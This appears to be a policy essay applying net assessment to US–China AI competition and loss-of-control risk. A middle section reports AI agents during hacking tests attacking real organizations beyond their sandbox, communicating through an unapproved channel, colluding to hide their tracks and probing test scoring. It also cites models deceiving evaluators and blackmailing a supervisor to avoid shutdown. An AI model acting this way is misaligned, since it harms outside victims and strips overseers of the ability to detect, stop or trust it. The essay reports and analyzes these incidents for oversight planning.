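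The spending figures understate China's strength because its developers charge much less. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The work cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. But OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so an American company can match Chinese prices too.

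The American AI industry is also more concentrated than China's. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. The failure of one developer would therefore hurt China less. But China has few chips and divides them among many companies, which makes it harder for any of them to train the largest models.

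The United States and China may be closer in AI adoption than the American ranking suggests. ByteDance's AI app has 380 million users, about 27 percent of China's population. That is nearly the same as the American rate, although the American figure covers all AI use rather than a single app. Neither figure measures whether AI makes factories or hospitals work better. Some American adoption is also a success for China, since Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

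Analysts disagree about whether a lag of months matters. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks of getting a new model. The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a few months' lead would hardly matter. Each is probably right about a different kind of work. Military hackers can use a better model almost at once because they already work on computers, but a drone force has to buy aircraft, train crews and change its doctrine.

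Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most Pentagon AI programs get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection. China can direct its companies more easily than the United States can, but its army has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how well it would use what those companies supply.

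### Whether China is trying to build AGI

SCSP's memo compares the two countries at three levels. The United States was ahead on the first, current AI (models, investment, new companies, patents and publications). SCSP put China ahead on the second, national ambition. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly aim at AGI, while the United States had no national program named for it. The third level, infrastructure, was mixed, since the United States led in chips and cloud services and China led in electricity and mobile networks. SCSP concluded that China's system was "more organized to pursue AGI."

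The second level is the weak one because it counts government programs, while the organizations trying to build AGI in the United States are companies. OpenAI's stated mission has been AGI for years, and it spends far more than the two Beijing institutes. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often misjudge China by mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. SCSP's evidence on ambition could be criticized for the first mistake.

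Chan told Congress nearly the opposite. He said Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI across manufacturing, health care, science and government. He describes "several different AI races," in which China works on making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting them into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robots are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan grants that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. He also says China's focus comes partly from its shortage of chips and capital. This matters for forecasting because China may change its aim once it has enough chips.

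Some of Chan's evidence fits the other view equally well. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that China supports robots both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI, on the theory that a machine becomes intelligent by acting in the physical world. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one plan. Chinese documents cannot settle the matter because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI," as the skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate *An anon asks the question* points out.

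Marshall would have looked at what Beijing does. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, recounts a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked whether Xi Jinping would find American developers' lead nearly intolerable if he believed what they say about AI. Beijing has not acted as if it finds the lead intolerable. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but no chips had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies toward domestic suppliers. A government that expected AGI to arrive within two or three years and decide the contest would probably have taken the chips, while one that expected AGI in fifteen years might refuse them to help its own industry. The refusal is therefore decent evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI, but poor evidence about its long-term aims.

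CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) interprets China's approach to AI in four ways and finds some truth in each. It calls the approach "a messy and still-developing mix." AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This mixed account is the most convincing of the answers, and it fits what Marshall learned about the Soviet Union. Chinese officials want growth, some developers want AGI, and chipmakers want protection from Nvidia, so their combined behavior need not follow from any single aim.

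### What a lead is worth

If both countries are racing to AGI, the rows for compute and frontier models matter most, and the United States is clearly ahead. A seven-month lead could be decisive if the first AGI quickly helped to build better ones. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and offices, its officials can accept a seven-month lag as long as the models are cheap and good enough. They would care more about electricity, robots and adoption. The United States could then reach AGI first and still lose ground in manufacturing, while China, even if it met all its adoption targets, could be unprepared for AGI as powerful as American developers expect.

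The race to build frontier AI and the race to use AI are connected, since factories need good models and model developers need customers. But an American lead at the frontier does not show that the United States is ahead in using AI, any more than Chinese success with robots shows that China is close to AGI.

CNAS adds a reason for caution even if there is one race and one winner. AGI would not produce power by itself. It would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS thinks that turning AGI into power could prove unworkable in some cases. It proposes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects.

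The differences between the two countries suggest where each mechanism might stall. Growth depends on firms using the technology, so a country that built AGI first but adopted it slowly could lose much of its advantage to a rival a few months behind. China's free models already give it wide reach for influencing information, but anyone who downloads one can retrain it to give different answers. Except in hacking, new military capabilities have to go through the same slow training and procurement as other weapons.

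Loss of control of AI systems is different because it could hurt the leading country as much as the one behind, and none of the usual comparisons measures how close either country is to it. The political effects of AI could also hurt the more successful country. If AI put many people out of work, unrest would probably come first where adoption was fastest.

### What neither side can see

Epoch and AISI have measured lags only between models that outsiders could test, but developers also have unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models outsiders cannot see, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. If American developers hold models back longer than Chinese developers do, the measured lag is too short. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models closed, which will make the comparison harder.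 American developers are secretive too. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index.

All the public comparisons leave out classified programs. An assessor can still estimate limits on their size, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of power. A secret Chinese program on that scale would have to take chips from companies that already complain of a shortage, and somebody might notice. A program that adapted an existing model for the army would need far fewer chips and would be much easier to hide.

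Asking how the rival measures the balance is especially useful here because it concerns what Chinese leaders believe and does not require access to their laboratories. American Affairs, a policy journal, criticizes Americans for judging the contest by benchmarks, data centers and AGI timelines, and rarely by the categories the Chinese emphasize, such as adoption. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the new generation of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese officials who met those targets could believe China was winning while officials in Washington, looking at Epoch's index, believed the United States was.

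Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are in the lead." That can be China's reason only if Chinese leaders also think the United States is in the lead.

Some people in China do seem to watch the frontier. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos by comparing China to a swordsman facing a Gatling gun. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap between the two countries' best models had fallen to about 3 percent, "the lowest on record." Stanford's figure was already lower in March, and was briefly 0.4 percent in February 2025, so the newspaper must have used another measure or overlooked the earlier figures. But China Daily is a state newspaper that publishes in English, so its choice of measure is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to think than of what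 Chinese planners believe.

Those beliefs can also change quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles that follow the leaders' confidence in China's technology and the state of the economy. After DeepSeek's success, confidence rose while growth stayed weak, the first time the two had diverged since 2017. A shift in how Beijing allocates chips may be the earliest sign that its aim has changed. If it moved chips from cloud companies and robot makers to one or two developers, it would be giving up some of the adoption it says it wants, and an assessor would have good reason to conclude that it had started racing to AGI.

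## AI that escapes its developers' control as a third party

A comparison of the United States and China allows for one side to win or for neither to pull ahead, but with AGI both could lose because the system serves neither. If an American company trained a misaligned AGI and then lost control of it, the usual balance would have counted the model as an American success until that moment, because it treats a model as an asset of the country that built it. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic showed that a company may refuse what the state wants, but a misaligned AGI would not do what they wanted even if the company and the state agreed completely.

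American leaders often talk about AI as a contest with two sides. In September 2026, a journalist asked President Trump whether he worried about AI causing human extinction. Trump said no, and that he worried about the United States failing to win (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

### Warnings to Congress

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he thought the opponent in that race was the technology itself. He had made the same argument at greater length in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk published that May, where he warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe."

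Beall wanted tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI and stronger deterrence. He also wanted a treaty with China, because nobody knows how to build very advanced systems that people can reliably steer. He argued that the United States had to dominate the race with China without causing a disaster by losing control of AI. That is hard to do if the speed that helps against China also makes a loss of control more likely, and Beall did not say how much safety he would give up for speed. He also confidently predicted that no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence, though nobody has built a superintelligence.

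Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, had given a Senate subcommittee a wider list in March. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, warned that AGI might:

- give the first country to build it a decisive "wonder weapon," such as a crippling cyberattack
- shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it
- teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons
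- act independently enough to count as an actor on the world stage
- make the period before its arrival unstable, as countries and companies race to build it.

Net assessment can handle the wonder weapon and the slower shift in power reasonably well, since in both cases one state gains on another. It has no obvious way to account for an AGI that acts independently. Mitre's example was a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its confines and operates across computer networks. He asked the government to prepare contingency plans for a loss of control as well as for a Chinese breakthrough.

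A year later, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) connected the two dangers in a RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their own future while living alongside it, and that they can arrange this only if the competing powers are stable enough to let them. The two conditions depend on each other. According to Yuan (2026), whose summary for Chinese readers was published by Fudan University under the same title, the RAND paper finds that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed." Fudan's translation of the paper shows some academic interest in China but reveals little about what Beijing thinks.

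James Baker, the paper's second author, is almost certainly the man who succeeded Marshall at ONA and ran it until 2025. RAND's page for the paper has no biography of him, but the Council on Foreign Relations' staff profile, *Jim Baker*, lists the former director as a senior adviser at RAND. Two months after the paper came out, he joined Anthropic. In an interview for Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), he said that people were spending too little time on the implications of AI that improves itself, and that the greatest risk was to the long-term viability of present institutions.

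Baker, Marshall's successor, therefore regards the problem as strategic, but that doesn't mean ONA had a way to assess it. The office's best-known AI study under him, from 2016, was about war. It concluded that robotics and AI would make fighting cheaper and faster and would reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

Before AI agents attacked a real company in July 2026, the evidence for these warnings came mostly from theory and controlled tests. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that tried to deceive their evaluators, or to blackmail a fictional supervisor who was about to shut them down.

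Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Sanger and Volz add that the agents appeared to work together to hide their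 tracks.

Other laboratories soon reported incidents of their own. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also cites an incident report from the British AI Security Institute and a WIRED article about the escape of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If WIRED was right, Chinese developers have the same problem as American ones.

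These incidents are strong evidence that frontier models can attack real targets nobody told them to attack, and can continue for days. Developers may be slow to notice, since Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Isolation that engineers trusted also failed at more than one company.

The evidence of lasting loss of control is much weaker. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, and there is no public record of a developer trying and failing to shut a system down. The models were also taking hacking tests, so they already had instructions to attack something. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask how outsiders could tell a model's own behavior from the effect of a poorly written test, and note that the companies' reports varied in detail and rigor. METR's account suggests that the agents went much too far in pursuing an assigned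 task, but not that they had a plan for what to do afterward.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, treats loss of control as a matter of degree in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Participants at a September 2025 meeting in the US Capitol worried less about isolated errors than about sustained behavior that people would find hard to detect, interrupt or reverse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The July attack was hard to detect but apparently not hard to interrupt. A more capable system that went unnoticed for nine days could do a good deal to make itself hard to interrupt.

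### What officials expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite these incidents in a report on a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The respondents gave a median probability of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

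Other answers suggest that many respondents took AI operating outside human control to mean something milder than disaster. Only 26 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. If any unauthorized action counts as AI operating outside human control, it had arguably already happened by the time the survey closed on 15 July.

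The sample may also lean toward people who worry about AI. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, and its researchers acknowledge that this may have brought in too many people with a special interest in the subject. The summer's incidents had little chance to influence the answers. The lead author said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that they all happened after the survey closed. The attack on Hugging Face in fact ended two days before the survey closed, but the public didn't learn of it until a day after the survey closed.

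The answers about preparation are more useful to an assessor than the probabilities, because they are judgments about institutions the respondents know from the inside. Respondents split evenly, 39 percent to 39 percent, on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and many pointed out that the government has no procedure for acting on such a sign. Twenty-six percent thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, and 48 percent said this depended entirely on how the system was set up.

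They still worried most about human opponents. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to the country, while 39 percent included people gradually handing over decisions to AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, invoke Marshall in their foreword. They recommend looking for a lasting asymmetry instead of matching a competitor move for move, and they think a better ability to test AI systems could give the United States one.

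AI researchers disagree at least as much as officials. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more that a few owners will control AI and, through it, what people read and hear. Both opinions are informed, but an assessor cannot treat either as data as he would a count of chips. He can instead ask how high the risk would have to be to change a decision.

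### How much risk a lead is worth

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the United States can either race to build AGI or proceed with caution. It has a 70 percent chance of being first if it races and a 50 percent chance if it is cautious; otherwise China is first. If the United States is cautious, whoever builds AGI has a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States races, that chance is r.

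If r is 20 percent, racing gives the United States a 56 percent chance of controlling AGI and China a 24 percent chance, with a 20 percent chance that nobody controls it. Caution gives each country a 47.5 percent chance, with a 5 percent chance that nobody does. A two-sided balance would show that racing raises the American chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, but it has no category for the outcome in which both countries lose, which racing makes four times as likely.

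Whether racing is worth it depends on what else the United States values. If it values nothing except being first and in control, racing is worth 0.7 × (1 − r) and caution is worth 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. Caution is then better when r is above about 32 percent. When r is 20 percent, racing is better, at 0.56 compared with 0.475.

Suppose an AGI under Chinese control is worth half as much to Americans as one under their own. Racing is then worth (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) × (1 − r), or 0.85 × (1 − r). Caution is worth (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.95, or about 0.71. The threshold falls to about 16 percent, so caution is now better at 20 percent. Two officials who agree on every probability could therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about how bad it would be to live with a Chinese AGI.

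If one's own controlled AGI is worth 1, a rival's is worth v, and a loss of control is worth 0, the threshold is 1 − 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5v) / (0.7 + 0.3v). The table also covers the case where racing raises the chance of being first only to 60 percent.

| Value of a rival's controlled AGI | Caution is better above this risk, if racing gives a 70% chance of being first | The same, if racing gives 60% |
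|---|---|---|
| As good as one's own (v = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Half as good (v = 0.5) | 16% | 11% |
| No better than a loss of control (v = 0) | 32% | 21% |
| Worse than a loss of control (v = −0.5) | 57% | 41% |

The row for v = 0 reflects the assumption behind the usual talk of winning, that only being first and in control counts. This implies that AGI run by the Chinese government would be no better than AGI run by nobody. Some Americans may believe that, but they should have to say so. Anyone who thinks Chinese-run AGI would be even worse than uncontrolled AGI can consistently accept a better than even chance of losing control.

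The example makes several simplifying assumptions, including that China does not respond to what the United States does and that the risk under each policy is the same whichever country gets there first. If American racing led China to race too, racing would add less to the American chance of being first, and the threshold would fall, as the last column shows. Formal models of racing account for such responses. The survey's median of 33 percent happens to lie close to one of the thresholds, but it cannot serve as r, because the officials were not asked about a policy of racing and many seem to have had milder events in mind.

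Even so, a threshold suits net assessment better than a forecast does. An assessor can tell the secretary of defense the level of risk at which speed stops being an advantage, and let him decide how much a Chinese AGI would matter.

### A hazard or a competitor

One objection is that a misaligned AI does not belong in a net assessment. The method compares competitors, which have aims and respond to each other's moves. Reactor meltdowns and earthquakes have no aims, so analysts don't treat them as competitors. If AI that escapes control is a hazard of that kind, engineers should estimate how likely it is and reduce that likelihood, as they did with nuclear accidents. Some of the survey's respondents thought people could still manage systems that have no will of their own. The July attack gives this view some support, because the agents were apparently seeking information about a test score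 and were not hostile to the United States.

Unlike a natural hazard, a system that can plan and conceal may behave well during a test and differently afterward, so a good result is not reliable evidence of safety. Measurements of a river are reliable evidence about the next flood because the river rises by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it. The assessor of an AI system has to ask something close to Marshall's question about Soviet planners, namely what the other side has noticed about how he measures it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude from the summer's incidents that AI can deceive human operators and collude in secret to solve difficult tasks. A system can do both without being conscious or having any ambition that outlasts the task.

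That reply is enough to show that accident statistics are inadequate, but not that today's agents are comparable to a great power. The Soviet general staff kept its aims for decades, whereas developers replace a model within months, and two misaligned models might have different aims. A disloyal official is a better comparison than a meltdown or a rival state. His employer has to allow for concealment and cannot rely on his reports about himself, but also pays him, decides what he may see and can usually dismiss him. A system would become a full competitor if it could keep itself running and gather resources after its developer had tried to stop it.

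People could also lose control without any deception. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people are handing more and more power to AI as it automates the economy. An assessor who watched only for AI systems escaping would miss this.

### Three repairs

The obvious way to include a misaligned AGI in the comparison is to add a third column beside the United States and China. This would make it hard to overlook the possibility that both countries lose. But the column would be hard to fill in, because a misaligned AGI has no budget, doctrine or history to study. It would run on American or Chinese chips, at least at first, so its strength would have to be subtracted from that of one of the two countries, and nobody could say how much to subtract until the loss had happened. A single column also suggests a single actor, when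 there might be several systems with different aims, or no such system at all.

A third player makes more sense in a war game. Participants at the Capitol meeting discussed planning and games that include loss-of-control incidents. A Control team could have some players act for an escaped AI system and see whether Red and Blue shared what they knew about it or suspected each other of having sent it. The result would depend on the players' guesses about how such a system behaves, but the reactions of Red and Blue would still be useful.

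Another repair is to draw up a separate balance between each state and its own AI systems. To give the balance the two sides the method requires, the assessor would compare what the systems can do without permission, such as how long they can work unsupervised and how well they can hide it, with people's ability to notice, stop and undo what the systems have done. The assessor could also track trends in both. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents were probably responsible. If that time fell from one incident to the next while the agents grew more capable, the overseers would be keeping up.

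This balance can also cover the gradual loss of control that worries Krueger. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking over time how many of those whose agreement settles a decision are still human, and checking whether an organization could return to human decisions if it had to. It also points out that no single change has to look catastrophic.

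An assessor with a balance for each country could look for asymmetries between them. Beijing's firmer control over its companies helps only if it learns of an incident, and a company that depends on official favor has good reason to hide one. American companies disclosed several incidents within weeks, partly because the victims were outside companies that could report the incidents themselves.

The balance between AI capability and human oversight is hard to assess because developers hold most of the data, and a model that behaves differently when tested will distort the rest. It is also harder to score than the Cold War balance, in which Washington wanted Soviet forces to be weak. Every government wants its own AI systems to be capable, so the aim is for oversight to grow at least as fast as capability, but nobody yet has a good way to measure both on the same scale.

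The last option is to leave net assessment as it is and have specialists assess the danger in a separate risk assessment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) takes this approach, using "indications and warning," the intelligence practice of watching for signs that usually come before an attack. Specialists could estimate probabilities and recommend safeguards, both of which Marshall's assessors avoided.

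There is also a moral argument for separation. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies leaders may consider, and that they should weigh national advantage only within that limit. On this view the threshold example is mistaken, because it lets a better chance of beating China offset a higher chance of losing control. The argument is attractive, but applying it requires choosing a maximum acceptable risk. In the example even caution carries a 5 percent risk, so a limit of zero would rule out every policy. The officials in the survey disagreed widely about the limit. Asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for leadership in AI, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent and 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher. Of the 56 who gave a limit and also estimated the actual risk, 61 percent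 put that risk at or above their own limit.

A more practical drawback of a separate assessment is that nobody would have the job of putting together the two facts on which the threshold depends. The secretary of defense would read in one document that speed lengthens the American lead, and in another, perhaps from a different office and in a different month, that speed makes a loss of control more likely.

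The balance between each state and its own systems is the best of the three, because it relies on things people can observe and its result can be added to the main comparison as a row. Specialists should still estimate the risk of disaster, and the assessor can compare their estimate with the threshold. The assessor can hold off on adding the third column until a system has outlasted an attempt to shut it down. In the new row, the American entry could begin with OpenAI's nine days. The Chinese entry would be blank for now, but the report about Kimi K3 is a reason to start filling it in.

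## How Cold War nuclear assessments treated a danger both sides shared

A nuclear war would have ruined both the United States and the Soviet Union, so American assessors had already studied a contest that both sides could lose. They measured the nuclear balance in great detail, but mainly to see which side was ahead. Other people were largely responsible for preventing a war that neither side wanted.

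### Counting missiles and simulating an attack

The simplest measures of the nuclear balance were static, meaning they compared the forces as they stood in peacetime. Analysts counted launchers (missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers), warheads, and throw-weight, which is the payload a missile can send toward its target. An official could make the United States look strong or weak by choosing what to count. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054, but the United States had roughly twice as many warheads because it had begun putting several on one missile. The Soviets led in throw-weight, and increased that lead when they deployed the SS-18, which could lift seven or eight times as much as the American Minuteman III.

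None of these counts showed what would be left after an attack. To estimate that, analysts ran exchange calculations, in which one side fires first at the other's missiles. If the defender has N silos, the attacker aims k warheads at each, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo, then

survivors = N(1 − p)^k.

If each of k warheads independently has probability p of destroying a silo, the silo survives them all with probability (1 − p)^k. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos. If the Soviets aimed two warheads at each, and each warhead had a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, 160 silos would survive on average (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4).

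| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | One warhead per silo | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 700 survive | 490 | 343 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 160 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 40 | 8 |

The two-warhead attack uses 2,000 warheads to destroy 840 silos. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. The SS-18 could carry ten warheads, so 200 missiles would be enough, and the Soviets eventually had 308. This was why missiles with several warheads alarmed American analysts in the 1970s.

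The result depends heavily on p, which was partly a guess. If a warhead has an 80 percent chance of arriving and working, and then a 75 percent chance of destroying the silo, p is 0.6. Under the standard formula for attacks on hardened targets, halving the typical miss distance raises the 75 percent chance to more than 99 percent, and the number of surviving silos falls from 160 to about 41. The formula also assumes that warheads fail independently. If both warheads aimed at a silo came from the same missile, and the 20 percent failure rate was entirely due to the missile, about 250 silos would survive instead of 160. Nobody could check these assumptions against a real attack, because there had never been one.

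Even an accurate count of the surviving American missiles could not show whether a Soviet attack made sense. The 160 remaining missiles could destroy many cities, as could the American submarines at sea. The president might also launch the missiles on warning, so that the Soviet warheads hit empty silos. Whether the Soviets would risk an attack depended on what they expected him to do.

### How Soviet planners saw the same forces

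Marshall doubted that American calculations could show whether Moscow felt deterred, since Soviet planners probably measured the balance differently. Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, the defense company BDM interviewed former Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials under a contract for ONA. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) printed what they said alongside interviews with American officials, including Schlesinger, Brown and Marshall himself. John Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), used the interviews to compare American interpretations with the Soviet testimony.

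*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) publishes and summarizes the BDM study, which concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were already deterred. A 1968 Soviet defense ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to press a button, and asked whether this was "definitely an exercise."

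The Soviets misread the Americans too. Almost everyone BDM interviewed said the United States had seemed to be preparing a first strike. Part of their evidence was that American silos looked poorly protected in satellite photographs and stood close to their launch control centers. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first. An American who applied the survival formula would have taken the same silos as a sign of American weakness.

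Those opposite readings could have been disastrous in a crisis. According to BDM, American officials came to regard a preemptive Soviet strike (one launched because an enemy attack seems imminent) as unlikely. But Moscow kept the option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, although Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had opposed it so strongly that he forbade people to discuss it. American war plans also included a preemptive option, for use on "unequivocal" warning of attack. An American president who put his forces on alert as a precaution might therefore have convinced Moscow that an attack was coming, a danger that warhead counts would not have revealed.

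BDM also found that American analysts had underestimated the Soviet defense industry's influence. The factories delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, including some they did not want. When people proposed cutting missiles, industry officials objected that it would cause unemployment. Americans who took the stockpile as a measure of Soviet intentions would have thought the Soviets more aggressive than they were. Marshall's explanation of Soviet weapons programs had concentrated on the military services, and he was apparently not persuaded that the factories mattered so much. He wrote in a cover memo that he was not entirely satisfied with the study and that Hines had left BDM before finishing it.

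The interviews warrant caution because the retired officers were recalling events from decades earlier, and it suited them to describe their own plans as defensive and to blame the industrialists for the arms buildup. But their account of American silos is believable because it explains a fear that Americans had not known they were causing.

American analysts often underestimated Soviet forces. Wohlstetter (1974) compared American defense secretaries' forecasts with what the Soviets later deployed. In 49 of 51 cases the Soviets deployed more than the midpoint of the forecast range, and in 42 they deployed more than the top of it. Analysts could underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would build and still overestimate Soviet willingness to use them.

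Schlesinger had ordered another check in 1974, when he commissioned a history of the competition from Harvard historian Ernest May, political scientist John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. The three wanted to know whether each side was imitating the other, defending itself or pursuing aims of its own. They finished *History of the Strategic Arms Competition, 1945-1972* in March 1981. It was top secret and more than a thousand pages long. William Burr describes it in a tribute to May posted by Wampler (2009).

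The study found that, up to 1953, Washington had exaggerated Soviet power and discounted the damage done by the German invasion. American statements about the threat often reflected fear of what the Soviets might do more than evidence of what they were doing. In the study's view, the American buildup of the early 1950s was not purely defensive. Burr criticizes the study for giving little weight to Stalin's own security concerns. Another weakness is that it had to rely partly on American intelligence for the Soviet side, so it could not fully check the estimates that had shaped American policy.

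### Accidents, false alarms and locks

Most of ONA's nuclear assessments remain secret, so it is hard to know how much they covered accidents. Researchers working for the Pentagon did study command systems. For May's history, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) traced how the United States had controlled its nuclear forces and watched for attacks since 1945 in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. Their institute also wrote a history of Soviet command.

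Much of the practical work of preventing nuclear war took place outside these assessments. President Truman established presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). In 1958 Fred Iklé and two colleagues at RAND studied how an accident or a disobedient officer might set off a weapon, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents that could lead to nuclear war. Warning systems still failed, as in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the American warning computers and appeared to show a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars before concluding that the alarm was false.

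Diplomats addressed the danger of escalation through arms control. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, thought the purpose of arms control was to keep the balance stable, so that neither side would gain by striking first. Cameron writes that the 1972 agreements fitted this idea well. One limited missile defenses, leaving both countries open to retaliation. But the American negotiators did not all share Schelling's purpose. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election, and Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon, wanted to reverse Soviet gains.

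Leaving these dangers to specialists made more sense for mechanical failures than for misunderstandings, because a coded lock works whatever the enemy thinks. The engineers who built the hotline could not have known that Soviet generals took the weakness of American silos as a sign of aggression. One of BDM's interviewees, apparently General Gelii Batenin, said that each side's "tremendous misreading" of the other had made accidental strikes more possible, although he thought war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987, according to The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents. An office that studied how the other side saw the balance was better placed to find this danger than people who worked on locks or counted missiles.

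### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, and asks how useful the comparison is. The best-known proposal to draw on it is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data.

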